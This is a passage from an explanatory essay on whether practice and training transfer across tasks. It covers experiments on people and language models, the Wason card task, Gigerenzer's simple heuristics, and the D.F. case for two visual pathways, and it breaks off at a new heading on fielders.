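In one experiment, six people guessed the areas of about 125 pieces of paper. They then practised on rectangles, checking the true area after each guess, and retook the original test without checking. On rectangles like those they had practised with, their average error fell from about 14 square centimetres to 7. On triangles, circles and other shapes, it fell only from about 18 to 14.

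One person accounted for all of that smaller gain. They had noticed that they tended to guess too low, and correcting for this works with any shape. On average, the other five judged other shapes no better than before, though their error on the familiar rectangles fell from about 12 to 7.

Skill at judging area could even be specific to one size. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for pieces of 41 square centimetres, but 3.1 for pieces of 42. That difference could be luck, since the person made ten guesses at each size, but in four of six sets of results Thorndike and Woodworth found more such jumps than chance could plausibly explain.

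Another series of experiments used tasks closer to schoolwork. People practised marking certain kinds of word on a printed page, such as verbs or words containing both "e" and "s". After about 250 minutes of marking English verbs, one person's time for a set amount of text had fallen from 10 minutes 17 seconds to 7 minutes 11 seconds, and their errors had halved. When the same person marked other parts of speech, their time fell only from 42 minutes 36 seconds to 40 minutes 55 seconds, and their errors rose from 15 to 50.

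Thorndike and Woodworth also gave three of the tests twice to eight people who had no training in between. These people were 5 to 14% faster the second time, so repeating the test may explain some of the speed that trained people seemed to gain from training on other tasks.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task probably improves another only where the two have identical elements, such as a habit of eye movement, or the letter "s" in two different pairs of letters. Their experiments were rough, as they admitted, and had very few participants. They also believed that mental abilities hardly correlate, which a century of testing has contradicted. But better experiments have mostly supported their main finding.

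### A student who could remember 80 digits

Chase and Ericsson (1980) describe a much more extreme case in *Skilled Memory*. They read random digits, one per second, to a student they call SF, who repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. SF had an average memory and could repeat 7 digits at first. After about 250 hours of practice over two years, he could repeat about 80.

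On the fourth day, SF explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth, he started to treat groups of digits as running times, and his digit span jumped. He was a very good long-distance runner who knew which times were fast or slow over many distances. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later used ages for digits that could not be times, remembering 896 as the age of a very old man, 89.6 years.

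Chase and Ericsson tested this explanation with special lists. When they removed the running times and other easy patterns, SF's average span fell by about 20%, and on the first lists of that session it was almost back to where he had started. When every group of digits could be read as a running time, his span rose from 15.3 digits to 19.5.

After he had practised for three months, they tested him on consonants. He could repeat about six, which is normal. He had learned to store digits in long-term memory by linking them to things he already knew, but his short-term memory had not grown. Even at the end, he never held more than about six digits in his head that he had not linked in this way.

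Other people besides SF have learnt to repeat long strings of digits. Chase and Ericsson (1982), in *Skill and Working Memory*, report that a second person reached 68 digits with SF's system, and *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two more young adults who began with average spans and learnt to repeat 80 to 90 digits.

The earlier example of g included a digit span test. SF's score on this test rose more than tenfold, but that clearly doesn't mean his general ability rose too, because his score no longer measured what it measures in other people.

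Thomson's theory was that tests correlate because they share many mental elements. In the earlier example, vocabulary and arithmetic had a correlation of 0.56. If practice at vocabulary strengthened all of its elements equally, the gain in arithmetic would be 56% as large as the gain in vocabulary, relative to the normal spread of scores on each test. Training experiments very rarely find that much transfer. So if Thomson was right about the correlations, practice must mostly add something new and specific to the task, such as SF's running times, and leave the shared elements largely unchanged.

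### What chess masters remember

A chess master who looks at a position from a game for five to ten seconds can put nearly every piece back in its place, whereas a novice manages three or four. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon tested whether masters simply have outstanding memories by showing players boards with the pieces placed at random. Players of every skill level did badly. Chase and Simon concluded that a master recognises patterns familiar from years of study and play.

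Chase and Ericsson collect similar results from other fields. Bridge experts remembered a hand almost perfectly when it was sorted by suit, but did no better than other players when it was unsorted. Very experienced programmers could recall 18 lines of a working program, but only 6 of a scrambled one.

One experiment used go and gomoku, two games that share a board and stones but have different aims. Marc Eisenstadt and Yaakov Kareev taught people both games and later asked them to remember a position from each. The two positions were the same, but one was rotated and had its colours swapped so that nobody would notice. People remembered almost twice as many of the stones that mattered in the game they thought they were looking at.

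Apart from this last experiment, these studies mostly compare people who already had a skill with people who did not, so they show less about training than SF's case does. But the results with random boards and scrambled programs rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that experts just have better memories in general.

### Brain training and the choice of control group

Companies sell computer exercises with the claim that practice will improve thinking in general. Owen, Hampshire and colleagues (2010) tested this claim in *Putting brain training to the test*. They had 11,430 people train online for six weeks. One group practised reasoning and planning, and another practised a wider mix that included memory, attention and arithmetic. A control group searched the internet for answers to obscure questions. People improved at every task they practised, but the gains did not carry over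 to other tasks, even closely related ones.

*Online games training aging brains* objects that many of the participants trained too little. Its own trial of training games for older people found a modest gain in inductive reasoning but none on six other measures, two each for working memory span, divided attention and task switching. With that many measures, one or two may improve by chance.

*Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* reports a smaller trial, where compliance is easier to check. For three months, 103 healthy older adults either used a commercial brain-training app or did a control activity. The app's users improved on all of its tasks, but they did no better than the control group on separate tests of memory, attention, processing speed and language.

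*A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training* (Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer, 2019) looked instead at 60,222 people who had taken tests online, and found no advantage for those who said they did brain training. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because people may take up brain training when they notice their memory getting worse.

Much of the disagreement in this field is about control groups. A passive control group does nothing between the two tests, while an active one does another activity that seems equally worthwhile. Suppose people gain two points from repeating a test, and another two from trying harder because they expect to improve. People given a useless training programme will then gain four points. The programme will seem to add two points if researchers compare it with a passive group, and nothing if they compare it with an active one.

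Fernand Gobet and Giovanni Sala have combined the results of many such trials. In *Cognitive Training* they report that working memory training, video games, music lessons and games that involve physical exercise produce almost no far transfer when trainees are compared with active control groups. Chess is the only activity they are less sure about, because too few trials have used an active control group, though those few also suggest no far transfer.

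The evidence for near transfer is stronger. Working memory training, in which people hold information in mind while working with it, seems to help with similar memory tasks. Sala and colleagues later combined meta-analyses covering both children and adults, and *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* cites the result against claims that such training improves reasoning or sporting performance. But even near transfer can be narrow. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* cites a meta-analysis of the n-back task, in which people say whether each item matches the one shown a certain number of steps earlier. The only notable transfer was to other versions of the same task.

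Researchers disagree about whether the type of control group is decisive. *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects* calls it the key reason for the conflicting results, and says that meta-analyses which separate the two types typically find no far transfer, and sometimes no near transfer. But *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* cites a meta-analysis in which the type made no difference. That result was for the overall effect of training, whereas Gobet and Sala's is for far transfer alone, so both could be right. Either way, nobody has shown that a few weeks of practice on a narrow set of tasks makes people better at thinking in general.

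### What a year of school does

The best evidence on the other side comes from ordinary schooling. Cleverer children tend to stay at school longer, so comparing people with more and less schooling can't show by itself that schooling raises intelligence. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates, covering over 600,000 people, from studies that tried to get round this problem in one of three ways. It reports gains in IQ points, on a scale where the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

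| Comparison | Average gain per extra year |
|---|---|
| People with similar scores on an earlier test but different amounts of education | 1.2 |
| People whom a new law did or did not keep at school for longer | 2.1 |
| Children born just before or just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 |

Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. Researchers could therefore compare young men from areas that had made the change with those from areas that had not. They used the scores of over 100,000 men who were tested at 19 for military service, and estimated that each extra year of schooling raised scores by 3.7 IQ points.

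The gains extended beyond school subjects. In the studies of new laws, an extra year of school raised scores on tests of reasoning, memory and speed by about 2.3 points. In the oldest group, whose average age was 71, the effect was still about 2.4 points.

The other two comparisons are less secure. The figure of 5.2 depends partly on tests of material that schools teach directly. For other tests it was 3.8, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that had followed these children into adulthood. The figure of 1.2 has a different weakness, because an earlier test never measures ability perfectly. Suppose two girls both score 110 at the age of 11, but the first was having a bad day and the second a good one. The first is more likely to go to university and to score well at 70, so a difference that already existed will look like an effect of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement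 reliability* allows for such errors and finds a smaller effect of higher education.

A method that uses genetic differences between people instead of a change in the law gives a similar answer. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* estimates a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points, for each extra year of education. The method assumes that the genetic differences affect intelligence only through education, which is hard to guarantee. Still, it seems fairly safe to say that school raises test scores.

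Most of the studies that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined used particular tests and did not estimate g, so they don't show whether school raises general ability or a collection of skills. Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary had examined this question in a 2015 paper, *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, using data on 1,091 people who took intelligence tests at ages 11 and 70.

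Ritchie, Bates and Deary used the tests' loadings on g, which in the earlier example were 0.8 for vocabulary and 0.6 for digit span. If school raised g, each test would gain in proportion to its loading, so vocabulary would gain a third more than digit span, whereas if school taught particular skills, the gains could follow any pattern. They found that the data fitted direct effects on particular skills better than an effect on g.

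This result comes from one group of people, whose education was not randomly assigned. Its meaning also depends on what g is. If g is a real capacity that causes the correlations, school seems not to affect it. If g only summarises abilities that overlap or help one another, there is no separate capacity for school to raise, and improving many abilities is the most general improvement possible.

Schooling also differs greatly from brain training. Pupils spend hundreds of hours a year on many subjects, and they practise skills that help in almost any test, such as reading instructions carefully and concentrating on a dull problem. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that better strategies and test-taking skills may explain part of the gain in reasoning and memory. All this is compatible with Thorndike and Woodworth's view, since broad training gives people more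 elements that other tasks share.

### Transfer in language models

Experiments on language models can be cleaner, because researchers can train two copies of the same network differently and compare them. After a model has learnt to predict text, developers usually train it further in two ways. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked examples word by word. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own attempts, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

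Chu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with imitation in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another task, the model had to find a route through city streets, and the test changed the terms for directions. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rules, while imitation made it worse. In the text version of the route task, accuracy rose from about 81% to 92% with reinforcement learning and fell to about 1% with imitation.

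The fall was probably so steep because the model kept using the old terms whatever the new instructions were, not because it could no longer find its way. Research on people would also class this as near transfer, since only one rule of the task changed. And reinforcement learning worked only after Chu and colleagues had used some imitation to get the model to answer in a consistent format.

Huan and colleagues looked for transfer between less similar tasks in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They took more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning, such as coding, science questions and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Their "transferability index" divides a model's percentage gain in another field by its percentage gain in mathematics. If training improves a model's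 mathematics score by 50% and its coding score by 10%, the index for coding is 20%. If the coding score falls, the index is negative.

Only some models carried their gains over to other fields. Because these models differed in many ways, Huan and colleagues also trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning generally improved in other fields too, while those trained by imitation often lost some of their general abilities. Imitation also changed the models' internal activity and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning builds on a model's own successful attempts, so it adjusts things the model could already do, and less else needs to change.

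Later work suggests that the choice of examples explains part of the difference. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem and learns from the contrast between those that succeed and those that fail. If it makes eight attempts at a problem it solves 1% of the time, all eight will fail in 92% of cases, and it will then learn nothing. If it solves the problem half the time, the eight attempts will all succeed or all fail in fewer than 1% of cases. The model therefore learns nothing from most problems that are much too hard or too easy, whereas imitation trains it on every example.

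*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the examples used for imitation. It also cites evidence that small models trained to imitate a stronger one can reason better than models trained by reinforcement learning. So the claim in Chu and colleagues' title is too simple. How far training carries over seems to depend on the method, on which examples a model learns from, and on how much those examples change it.

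The models had already read a great deal of code before these experiments began, so none of the experiments shows that a model can learn programming from mathematics. Training in mathematics may have taught them to work in smaller steps or check their results, which would help them use knowledge they already had. That benefit is real and resembles what school may do for people, but it depends on extremely broad earlier training.

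### Why failed transfer does not rule out adaptability

People transfer little from one practised task to another, yet they learn new tasks all the time. SF's practice with digits did not improve his memory for consonants. He might have been able to learn a code for consonants too, and his score of six consonants is not evidence against that.

Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged that they had tested the effect of training on ability, "not on the ability to improve". Practice at one task might leave a person no better at another at first, but able to learn it faster. They did let one person practise a new task, marking words that contained "a" and "d". Over about 22 minutes, errors fell from 51 on the first four pages to 13 on the last four. This person had already spent hours on similar tasks, but without an untrained person for comparison, we can't tell whether that helped.

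A test of transfer mostly measures the competence a person already has when a new task begins, rather than their adaptability. A general capacity for learning could produce very specific skills, and practice might not enlarge that capacity. The failures of brain training therefore count against the idea that intelligence grows stronger with exercise, as a muscle does, but they don't rule out a general capacity for learning.

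The human results fit part of what Goldfeder and colleagues propose, an adaptable learner that develops specialised skills. They give less support to the idea that each new skill must weaken others. SF's memory for digits grew tenfold while his memory for consonants stayed normal, and what he gave up was mainly time. By contrast, in the language models that lost general abilities through imitation, the new training directly altered the parameters that held their old skills. The models trained by reinforcement learning show that a network can avoid much of that loss.

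Chu, Huan and their colleagues also measured how well models performed after training, not how quickly they could learn something new. To compare how adaptable people and models are, researchers would have to give both an unfamiliar task and count how many examples each needed to become good at it.

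## Reasoning and judgement: simple rules fitted to a task against general methods

Someone who can learn almost any task may still reason well about some subjects and badly about others. Psychologists have often studied this with a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. The original version takes very little logic, but most people get it wrong. They do much better when the puzzle is about people breaking a social rule.

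### Wason's four cards

*Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) describes a standard version of the selection task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, G, 7 and 8. The rule is that if there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to judge whether the rule is true.

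The answer is the A and the 8. The rule is false if the A has a number other than 7 behind it, or if the 8 has an A behind it. The 7 doesn't help, because the rule allows any letter behind it. Only about 10% of people choose correctly, and most choose the A and the 7, or the A alone.

In another version, you are a police officer enforcing the rule that anyone who drinks beer must be over 19. The cards represent four people and show "beer", "Coke", "16 years" and "22 years". Most people see that they must check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, which correspond to the A and the 8. When breaking the rule means taking a benefit without meeting its conditions, 65 to 80% of people typically answer correctly.

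Rules about what people must do often helped them reason correctly even when the rules were unfamiliar, while some familiar rules with no "must" in them did not help. These results counted against psychologists' first explanation, which was that concrete, familiar content improved reasoning.

### Catching cheaters

In *The logic of social exchange*, Cosmides (1989) offers an evolutionary explanation that she developed with John Tooby. People who cooperate for mutual benefit need to notice anyone who takes the benefit without giving anything in return. Our ancestors faced this problem throughout their long history as hunter-gatherers, so Cosmides expects natural selection to have produced a reasoning mechanism specifically for social exchange.

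Such a mechanism would sometimes give logically wrong answers. Suppose an office has a rule that anyone who takes a cake puts a coin in the tin. To see whether the rule has been broken, the logical answer is to check the people who took a cake and those who didn't pay, and someone looking for cheaters would check the same people. If the rule is reversed, so that anyone who puts in a coin takes a cake, the logical answer is to check the people who paid and those who took no cake. Someone looking for cheaters would still check the same people as before, so on Cosmides's theory people should get the reversed rule logically wrong. She ran eight tests designed to separate her theory from rivals based on familiarity or on learned rules about permission, and reports that all eight supported hers.

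Cosmides also argues that general mechanisms couldn't have been enough, because no single standard of success applies in every domain. That seems too strong, because an animal that learns from hunger, pain and the approval of others has a rough standard that covers many domains. She acknowledges that her experiments don't test how the mechanism develops, so people might learn it from years of being cheated and being told to take turns.

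### Relevance

Sperber and colleagues doubt that most people consciously reason about the cards. They think people interpret the rule as they would any other remark, drawing consequences from it until it seems relevant enough, and then choose the cards that test those consequences. The rule about letters and numbers brings to mind a card with an A and a 7, whereas the drinking rule brings to mind a teenager with a beer, who would be breaking the rule.

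If this is right, the puzzle doesn't have to involve cheating. Suppose a zoo's white tigers are rumoured to be blind, and the keeper replies that if a tiger is white, it can see. Because of the rumour, listeners will think of a blind white tiger and should realise they need to check the white tigers and the blind ones. Sperber and colleagues predicted that a suitable context could produce correct answers on any subject, and they report that four experiments with factual rules supported this.

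They also cite an older result that a theory of cheating can't explain. When the rule is that a card with an A does not have a 7, about 60% of people answer correctly, even though the content is still letters and numbers. The word "not" may draw attention to the forbidden combination. But the A and the 7 are now the correct cards, so people who just choose the cards mentioned in the rule would also be right.

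The two famous versions are also different tasks. In the letters and numbers version, people have to find out whether the rule is true, but in the police officer version they take the rule for granted and look for people who break it. The gap between 10% and 65 to 80% therefore does not measure the effect of subject matter alone.

Defenders of the cheating theory reply that the word "must" in a rule isn't enough to make people look for violations. They report that people look mainly when a violation would reveal someone who intends to cheat, and not when it would be accidental or bring no benefit. This is good evidence against an explanation based on "must" alone, but weaker evidence against the relevance account, since an accidental violation may also seem less relevant.

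Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, try to explain relevance by how much people can expect to learn from each card. To test whether all ravens are black, for example, it makes sense to examine ravens rather than every object that isn't black. Even choosing only the A is less foolish than it looks. Sperber and colleagues calculate that if the A and the 8 each have an independent 50% chance of breaking the rule, someone who turns over only the A will be right about whether the rule holds 75% of the time.

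### The same puzzle for language models

Language models never had to exchange favours to survive, but the content of a problem affects their reasoning in a similar way. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that both models and people did better when the card problems were realistic. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Abe, Ozeki and colleagues gave nine models 160 problems. Half had arbitrary rules, and half had rules about what someone must or must not do, such as a nurse having to wear gloves if blood is spilled.

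Every model did better on the "must" rules. Without worked examples or a request for step-by-step reasoning, the advantage ranged from 5 to 45 percentage points. The largest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, solved all the "must" problems and 70% of the others. On the "must" problems, the models tended to favour cards that matched the words in the rule, even when the rule contained "not", as people often do.

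A system can therefore show the effect without an evolved mechanism for social exchange. But the models learnt from human writing, which may contain better reasoning about conduct than about arbitrary cards. Abe and colleagues also compared sensible rules with arbitrary ones, so the advantage may come partly from the rules making sense. They tested rules of conduct in general, not cheating in particular.

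### Deciding by one reason

Cosmides's proposed mechanism is specialised for one subject. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer studies heuristics, simple rules that ignore part of the available information. Many of them suit a particular pattern of information, whatever the subject. His best-known example, "take the best", is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure.

The rule checks cues, such as whether a city has rent control, one at a time from most to least valid. A cue's validity is R/(R + W), where R is the number of pairs it gets right and W the number it gets wrong, leaving out pairs in which both things have the same value on the cue. The rule stops at the first cue that distinguishes the two things and ignores the rest.

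*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) applies the rule to homelessness in American cities. This table shows the three most valid of its six cues, and each "yes" suggests more homelessness.

| Cue, in order of validity | Chicago | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|
| Has rent control | no | no |
| Has a lower share of empty homes than the median city | yes | no |
| Is warmer than the median city | no | yes |

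Rent control has the highest validity, 0.90, but it doesn't separate these cities. The next cue favours Chicago, so the rule picks Chicago without using temperature, which would have favoured New Orleans. The choice is correct, since Chicago had 6,618 homeless people per million and New Orleans 2,671. Counting the yeses on all six cues also favours Chicago, but only by four to three. However, take the best wrongly picks New York over Chicago because New York has rent control, although New York had only 5,024 homeless people per million.

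Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the rule on 20 data sets, on subjects such as house prices, rainfall and school drop-out rates. They compared it mainly with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that finds the cue weights that best fit the known data. They also tested tallying, which gives every cue the same weight. Each method learnt from half of the data and then made predictions about the other half.

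| Method | Cues used, on average | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted known data best but predicted new data worst. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall in *Homo Heuristicus* that experienced decision theorists had expected the take-the-best heuristic to predict 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

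Some details make the victory less impressive. In *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, Collins points out that one data set had 18 cues but only 57 schools, half of which were used for training. Regression was bound to do badly with so few schools. The contest also reduced the cues to yes or no, which discarded information that regression could have used. Hogarth and Karelaia (2004) report in *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables* that take the best and regression both reached 76% with exact values. Gigerenzer and colleagues also report that a Bayesian network, a more elaborate method that estimates how the cues depend on one another, was up to three points more accurate than take the best. Still, it is remarkable that a rule using so little information comes so close.

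### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the result with a standard formula for the average squared error of a prediction:

$$\text{total error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

When a method is fitted to each of many different samples of the same size, its bias is the difference between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance is how much its predictions differ from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

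Suppose a woman opens a new café and wants to predict how many lunches she will sell each day. Her old café sold an average of 50 a day. The new one averages 52, though she doesn't know this, and its daily sales have a standard deviation of 5, so the noise is 5 squared, or 25. If she always predicts 50, her bias is 2 and her variance is zero, so her total squared error is 2 squared + 0 + 25, or 29 on average. If she predicts the average of her sales so far, she has no bias, but her variance is 25 divided by the number of days.

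| Days of sales so far | Always predict 50 | Average so far | Best mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29 | 31.25 | 27.4 |
| 25 | 29 | 26 | 25.8 |

After four days, she would do better to ignore the new sales than to rely on them alone. From the seventh day, the average is better. A regression with many cues and few cases has a similar problem to the four-day average, because its weights depend too much on the particular cases used to fit it. The take-the-best rule does not estimate how the cues depend on one another, which often keeps its variance low. Gigerenzer and Brighton also tested a version of the rule that accounts for these dependencies. It fitted known data on German city populations better but predicted new cases worse.

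They conclude that a mind may be better off with "an adaptive toolbox of biased, specialized heuristics" than with one general-purpose method. The last column of the table is a reason to doubt that, because it shows that one method can start with a strong assumption and rely on it less as data accumulate. The mixture gives the new sales 39% of the weight after four days and 80% after 25, and it beats both other methods each time. In practice the café owner would have to estimate the right weights, so her gain would be smaller.

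*Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) applies this idea to the heuristics take the best and tallying, using them as starting assumptions that guide a regression when data are scarce but that enough data can override. The heuristics themselves are mathematically equivalent to a Bayesian method whose starting assumptions are so strong that no data could change them. The no free lunch theorem implies that every learner needs a bias, but not that the bias has to be so rigid.

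### When the general method wins

Regression does better with more data. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) compared versions of the rule with logistic regression, a form of regression for yes-or-no outcomes. On a large data set about mileage, logistic regression was the best method at every training size except the smallest.

Hogarth and Karelaia's analysis shows how quickly the advantage can shift from a single cue to regression as the number of cases grows. Suppose a regression with five cues accounts for 60% of the variation in the data it was fitted to. To correct for overfitting, we multiply the unexplained 40% by (n − 1)/(n − k), where n is the number of cases and k the number of cues. The share the regression accounts for then falls to 28% with 10 cases, but only to 58% with 100. A single cue with a correlation of 0.6 accounts for 36%, so it would beat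 the regression with 10 cases and lose to it with 100.

Which rule works best also depends on the relative importance of the cues. If three yes-or-no cues have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the second and third together can never outweigh the first, so a weighted sum always makes the same choice as take the best. If the weights are 3, 2 and 2, the second and third together can outweigh the first, so combining the cues has an advantage. When all the cues are about equally important, tallying is hard to beat.

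Hogarth and Karelaia found that positive correlations between cues favour relying on the single best cue, because the others mostly repeat its information. When cues tend to point in opposite directions, using more of them helps. None of these conditions alone determines which method predicts better. Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed an environment with uncorrelated cues of steeply falling importance, in which take the best has no bias. It still predicted worse than the version that considers dependencies between cues, because its variance was higher.

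### Choosing the right heuristic

Simple rules fitted to particular tasks are useful only if a person can pick the right rule for each task. Whatever does the picking has to work for many kinds of task, so it looks like a domain-general mechanism.

Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto think that people learn which heuristic to use from its results. In an experiment that Gigerenzer and colleagues describe, participants played bank consultants and used six cues to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. They received no feedback on the first 24 pairs, and only about 30% of their choices matched take the best. After that, they were told whether each choice was right. Take the best gave the right answer about 90% of the time for one group, and a weighted sum of all the cues did so for the other. Choices matching take the best became more common in the first group and rarer in the second,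 though nobody had told them about either strategy.

In Rieskamp and Otto's theory, each strategy has a strength, and people choose strategies in proportion to their strengths. When using a strategy brings a reward, its strength grows by the size of the reward. If take the best starts with a strength of 30 and a weighted sum with 70, people use take the best 30% of the time. After take the best brings a reward of 10 points, its share rises to 40/110, or 36%. People could choose a route to work by the same procedure, so it is domain-general, though very simple. It is less helpful with a new kind of problem, where no strategy has brought a reward yet.

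Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths addressed that weakness in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017). In their model, people learn to predict from a problem's features how well each strategy will do and how long it will take, then choose the one that best balances performance against time. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points, and one strategy is right 75% of the time and takes 2 seconds, while another is right 85% of the time and takes 12. If each second deducts 0.05 points, the slower strategy scores higher on average, 7.9 points to 7.4, but if each second deducts 0.2 points, the faster one does, 7.1 to 6.1. This fits an earlier experiment by Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage, in which people relied more on a one-reason rule when they had 20 seconds for a decision than when they had 50.

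Working out the exact costs and benefits every time could take longer than solving the problem. It would also bring back Ryle's regress, since choosing a strategy would require a strategy of its own. Lieder and Griffiths avoid this by assuming that people make quick predictions based on experience.

There may be no separate toolbox of heuristics. *Simple trees in complex forests* (2016) shows that a learning procedure can build the take-the-best heuristic from smaller components. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a single trained model that an observer could easily mistake for a collection of separate heuristics, because it relies on one cue, weighs several or treats them all equally, depending on the statistics of the problem.

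### General ability and correct answers

Keith Stanovich and Richard West studied who gives the answers that logic and statistics textbooks count as correct. In *Individual Differences in Rational Thought* (1998), they used scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, as a measure of general ability. Students with higher scores did better on many reasoning tasks, including abstract card problems and arguments in which logic conflicted with their beliefs. The correlations were moderate, so many able students still made mistakes.

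Stanovich and West think this supports the textbook answers, because it would be odd if the most able people were the most likely to be wrong. A defender of heuristics can reply that these students may be better at working out what the experimenter wants, or may have had more lessons in logic.

Their later results did not always fit this pattern. In another set of studies from 1998, ability made no difference to performance on the drinking-age problem. In 2008, they reported that many well-known biases were almost unrelated to ability. One is framing, where people react differently to a treatment depending on whether they are told that it saves 90% of patients or that it lets 10% die. Someone who sees both descriptions may notice that they are equivalent, but in these studies each person usually saw only one. Ability seems to help mainly when people notice that a tempting answer conflicts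 with something they know.

Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) gave 112 people 70 card problems about social exchange, safety precautions and arbitrary rules. People solved the social and safety problems more often and more quickly than the arbitrary ones. But those who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, and a single factor that summarised their accuracy correlated with g. This seems to conflict with Stanovich and West's result for the drinking-age problem, but one problem that most people solve is a poor measure of differences between people.

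People could have a special mechanism for noticing cheaters and still show this correlation, because every card problem also requires them to read instructions and keep a rule in mind. A general factor in accuracy would then reflect those shared demands.

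## Seeing, moving and handling things: experiments with people and robots

The card problems test reasoning, but turning over a real card also requires seeing it, reaching for it and gripping it. If intelligence is for action, skills like these should be central to it, and the brain should show signs of having evolved to serve them. Some of the best-known evidence that at least part of the brain evolved this way comes from a woman with a brain injury.

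### A woman who could post a card but not describe the slot

Carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988 left a woman known as D.F. with great difficulty recognising objects by sight. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* reports that she saw colours and textures normally but had trouble telling shapes, angles or distances apart.

The psychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale tested D.F. with an upright disc that had a large slot, set at different angles. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes the results. When D.F. tried to describe the slot's angle, or to show it in some other way, her answers had little or no relation to the actual angle. Yet she could put her hand or a card through the slot without difficulty, and video recordings showed her hand turning the right way as soon as it began to move. In a later version, she held a card and tried to match the slot's angle while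 keeping her arm still. She couldn't, so her problem was not just a lack of words for angles, but she could still put the same card through the slot accurately.

Milner and Goodale's explanation is that two main pathways carry visual information forward from the back of the brain. The lower, or ventral, pathway builds what we consciously see, while the upper, or dorsal, pathway guides actions such as grasping (summarised in Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014, *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*). D.F.'s worst damage was in the ventral pathway.

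People with optic ataxia, which usually follows damage to the dorsal pathway, have the opposite problem. According to *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions*, they can describe what they see fluently but have severe difficulty acting on it. Their difficulty is evidence against the possibility that posting a card is easier than describing a slot and so would survive almost any injury better.

### How far the division goes

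Scans showed that D.F. also had damage in her dorsal pathway, which this account assumes was intact. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, report that she reached and grasped poorly when the target was off to one side of where she was looking. They suggest that some actions may require the ventral pathway, or that the dorsal damage may have given D.F. mild optic ataxia.

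*Pointing in Visual Periphery* favours the latter. D.F. made large errors with both hands and on both sides, as one would expect from damage to the dorsal pathway in both halves of the brain. Whitwell and colleagues accept that this damage exists and think it explains her errors at the edge of her vision. They also accept that her grasping is slightly worse than normal, but point out that it is still far better than her ability to report what she is grasping. That gap remains the main evidence for two pathways, but researchers can no longer explain it by saying that one pathway is ruined and the other is untouched.

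Researchers have also used visual illusions to look for the same division in healthy people. A disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than an identical disc surrounded by large ones. In 1995, Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Goodale reported that when people reached for such a disc, the gap between their finger and thumb depended mostly on its true size, so the illusion seemed to affect how they saw the disc but not how they grasped it. Critics replied that people had compared two discs when judging but reached for only one. In 2016, Karl Kopiske and colleagues matched the two tasks more closely, testing 144 people in several laboratories, and found that the illusion affected grasping about as much as judgement. This result is a serious problem for a strict division, though it doesn't explain D.F.'s case.

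The action pathway also seems unable to do much alone. In 1994, Goodale and colleagues took an object away and asked D.F. to show, two seconds later, how she would have picked it up. Her grip no longer matched the object's size. *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds* adds that she grasped objects well but often failed to hold them by the right part for using them. A person has to know that an object is a hammer to choose where to hold it for hammering.

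D.F.'s case is therefore good evidence for a specialised mechanism that guides the hand. It fits less well with the broader claim that intelligence is for action, because the pathway she lost serves recognition, description and memory, which most people would count as the more intelligent part of seeing. The claim doesn't tell us much about how the mind works if it is stretched to include recognition on the grounds that recognising a hammer is useful only because it leads to hammering. Nearly any ability would then be "for action", including an astronomer's.

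### How a fielder knows where to run

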